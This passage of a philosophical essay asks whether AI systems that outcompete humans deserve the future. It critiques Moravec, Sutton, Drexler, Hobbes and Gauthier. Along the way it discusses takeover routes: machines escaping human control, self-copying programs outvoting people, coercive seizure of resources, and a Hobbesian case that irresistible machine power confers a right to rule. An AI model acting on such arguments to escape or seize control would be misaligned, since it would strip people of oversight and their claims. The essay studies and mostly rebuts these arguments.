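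Moravec told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is, but also that the free market would leave them a choice. They would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious. But freely choosing each upgrade would not mean consenting to human extinction, and the machines would also displace people who never bought one.

### Whether the machines would be humanity's children

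Moravec argues that robots would continue humanity and would no more cause extinction than a new generation of children does. But children do not usually cause their parents' deaths or displace their siblings. Machines that replaced people would also displace human children. The comparison works better if everyone alive can live out a full life and freely decides not to have human descendants. Moravec does hope for "a comfortable retirement", in which people arrange for "tame" superintelligences to look after them, though only "for a while".

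Patel told Sutton that kinship is not enough to justify handing over power. The Nazis were human, he said, yet people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Good parents do not plan their children's careers, but they do teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and Patel suggested treating AIs the same way. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents teach their children values anyway.

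Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. If they are free to choose, kinship cannot also be the reason for their choice. Being made by people is not enough to make something kin, because grey goo that escaped from a laboratory would also be a human creation. The case for kinship is stronger for a language model, because it learned from human writing. But parents' duties are greatest when a child is helpless, so kinship would be a better reason to protect weak AIs than to step aside for strong ones.

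Sutton also warns people against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". He is right that arriving first is a weak basis for a claim. Rules that favour whoever came first, like those of the whalers, are useful mainly because they prevent fights. But people's claim not to be killed does not depend on arriving first, since a baby born this morning has it too. Arriving later with greater abilities also does not give anyone a right to remove those already there.

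### Why fitness cannot choose the rules

As Huxley's example of a cooling climate showed, fitness depends on the environment. For companies and AI systems, the environment includes the law.

Suppose two AI systems deliver parcels. The careful one earns its owner $10 a trip. The careless one earns $14 but does $6 of damage to other people's property. If owners have to pay for damage, the careless system earns only $8 and the careful one spreads; otherwise the careless one spreads. The fittest system wins under either law, so a legislator can't choose between the laws by asking which one lets the fittest win. The legislator has to decide whether bystanders should bear the cost of the damage.

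A defender of competition might argue that competition should also select the rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that some customs spread because the groups that follow them prosper and grow. But which societies prosper also depends on the conditions under which they compete. A militarised society may do best if states are allowed to conquer one another, whereas a trading society may do better if treaties prevent conquest. Competition between societies therefore cannot decide whether conquest should be allowed.

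A contest without any rules would favour whoever was best at violence, so it would not be neutral, and its result would still depend on accidents such as the climate. It would also differ from the competition that AI companies are now winning, in which a company's bank balance gives it power only because banks and courts recognise the money as its property.

Winning under fair rules can give someone a claim to a prize, as it does in a race. A company that follows such rules has a claim to its profits, and an AI that could own property might have one too. But the claim is limited to the prize and doesn't extend to what the losers already own.

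### If the winner had no mind

A mindless replicator that outlasted humanity would have won the competition as completely as an intelligent machine that did the same, but few people would say it deserved to win. Drexler, who gave the best-known warning about such replicators, wrote that they might be "superior" in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, and that there was no reason to value grey goo "merely because it could spread". He applied the same reasoning to AI systems, arguing that if they displaced people, their victory would not make them better "by any standard but brute competitive ability".

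Drexler added that if people prevented grey goo, they would prove their own evolutionary superiority. Whether people turn out to be the fittest therefore depends partly on whether they resist, so someone who wants to side with the fittest cannot use the result to decide whether to resist.

If defenders of succession said that only an intelligent winner deserves the future, they would be giving up the argument from success. If intelligence gives the winner its claim, an equally intelligent AI that lost has the same claim, and people do not lose theirs by being defeated. Someone who thinks that winning is what counts would have to side with a mindless replicator that destroyed a civilisation of thoughtful machines.

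A better defence treats success as evidence of value. Beings that prevail might tend to have good qualities such as foresight and a willingness to cooperate. Suppose a possible successor is equally likely to have or to lack the qualities that make a being valuable. If successors with them win 60% of the time and those without them win 40%, learning that a successor won raises the probability that it is valuable from 50% to 60%. But if an inner life uses energy and brings no advantage, as in Bostrom's scenario of a thriving economy without consciousness, beings that lack value could win more often, and victory would then be evidence against value. Either way, examining the winner's qualities directly would be more informative.

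### What could give a being a claim

Philosophers have proposed several qualities that could make a being matter for its own sake. One is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Mattering in this way has little to do with success, as chickens show. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, which makes them one of the most successful birds in history by number, but many of them live in misery and their numbers do not make up for it.

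Another possible basis for rights is having interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the being itself. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only beings with interests can have rights, and that these interests require something like wishes or aims. A car needs petrol, but nothing matters to the car. Other philosophers, such as Paul Taylor, hold that every living thing has a good of its own. On that view, even a replicator might have some claim if it counted as alive, but so would every organism it destroyed.

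Agency, the ability to set goals and act for reasons, might also be enough. Immanuel Kant based human dignity on rational agency, and a similar view might cover an AI that reflected on its aims but felt nothing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats both consciousness and a strong form of agency as possible grounds for moral concern for AI.

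It is hard to tell which AIs have these qualities. A model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Moravec suggests that a robot could be programmed to say it is conscious, and asks how anyone could prove otherwise. But being unable to disprove the claim is not evidence for it, especially if somebody programmed the robot to make it.

None of these qualities depends on strength or winning. Suppose a company plans to delete an old AI model that few customers want. If the model can suffer or has plans of its own, it may have a claim to some consideration even though it lost in the market. A more popular model without these qualities would have no such claim. Sutton's concern about treating AIs as inferiors therefore makes sense without the argument from success.

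A machine could deserve good treatment without having a right to govern. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes people staying in charge on Earth by denying machines the vote. He expects them to have "few qualms" about this because designers can make robots that enjoy serving. In his account, superior intelligence does not entitle a machine on Earth to a vote, but "wild" intelligences that escape human control get the long-term future. He does not explain why escaping should improve their claim.

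### Handing over power on merit

One case for letting AIs govern does not rest on winning. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand over most important decisions because AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and faster than human decision-makers, but only once the AIs have passed several tests. For example, there should be strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, and they should first have succeeded at less important tasks such as running a company. An AI that outcompeted everyone but failed these tests would not qualify. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that amoral, profit-seeking AIs could take over most of the world's resources.

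Better judgement does not automatically give anyone authority. A doctor may know what is best for a patient and still need the patient's consent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who takes part in them, and compares handing control to AI to electing representatives. But voters can remove a representative who disappoints them, whereas people might be unable to remove an AI that had final control.

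The essay proposes giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they eventually made nearly all decisions. After 33 doublings, copies of a single program would outnumber the 8.2 billion people now alive. If every copy had a vote, the program that copied itself fastest could take over legally, even if all its copies thought alike. A fair system would need rules about who may make copies and how to count them, and those rules would need a justification other than the number of copies.

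### Bargaining power and what people are owed

A more serious reply comes from contractarians, who hold that the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would have reason to accept. What each side can offer or threaten therefore affects what others owe it. On this view, the ability to suffer is not enough to give a being a claim to justice.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that nothing is unjust where there is no common power to enforce agreements. People have reason to create such a power because they are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Very powerful machines might end that equality. Hobbes also argued that God has a right to rule because his power is irresistible, not because he created people. By the same reasoning, a machine with irresistible power might have a right to rule.

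Hobbes does not give the winner the right that the argument from success requires, unless the winner's power is irresistible. Without a common power, the strong do no injustice when they take what they want, and neither do the weak when they resist. Hobbes also thought that nobody could give up the right to defend their own life. On this view, the winner may take the future if it can, but people have no duty to let it.

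In David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), bargainers start from what each would have without the others and divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose AIs could produce 90 units of wealth alone, people could produce 10, and together they could produce 140. In a simple case like this, they split the extra 40 equally, so the AIs get 110 and people get 30. If working together added nothing, people would have no claim to the AIs' wealth under this theory.

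Gauthier does not allow a side to bring what it has gained by coercion into a bargain. If the AIs had first seized half of what people had, they could not count it as their own. One of his reasons is that people who accept a deal under threat have no reason to keep it once the threat ends. This argument gives the AIs a reason for restraint only if their threat might end, so it protects people least against a permanent winner, when they would need protection most.

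The theory also has an implication that many people will not accept. Gauthier admits that animals and severely disabled people, who may have little to offer in exchange, fall outside "a morality tied to mutuality". John Rawls denied that dividing goods according to each side's ability to threaten the other could count as justice. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to torture an abandoned baby already believes that some claims do not depend on bargaining power. Contractarians may treat such claims as matters of kindness instead of justice, but people at the mercy of a stronger AI would then have to rely on its kindness. Even the strictest version of the theory would give a mindless replicator no rights, because it cannot make or keep an agreement.

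### What selection puts out of reach

Selection may also limit what people can be morally required to do, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), Stephen feared that ethics "may get the worst of it" in Huxley's fight against the cosmic process. If every company that obeyed a rule went bankrupt while rivals that ignored it prospered, soon none of the remaining companies would obey it.

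This is a strong reason not to expect one company or country to sacrifice itself alone, but a weaker reason to oppose a rule that applies to everyone, like the factory law the Staffordshire potters wanted. Before calling a duty impossible, people should therefore ask whether an enforceable rule would make it feasible.

Even if no rule worked, that would only excuse people for failing. A town that cannot hold back a flood is not to blame for it, but that does not make the flood good. A temporary rule may also be worth having. One that kept people safe for a century would protect everyone alive in that time, and Huxley hoped for no more than "a certain measure of success".
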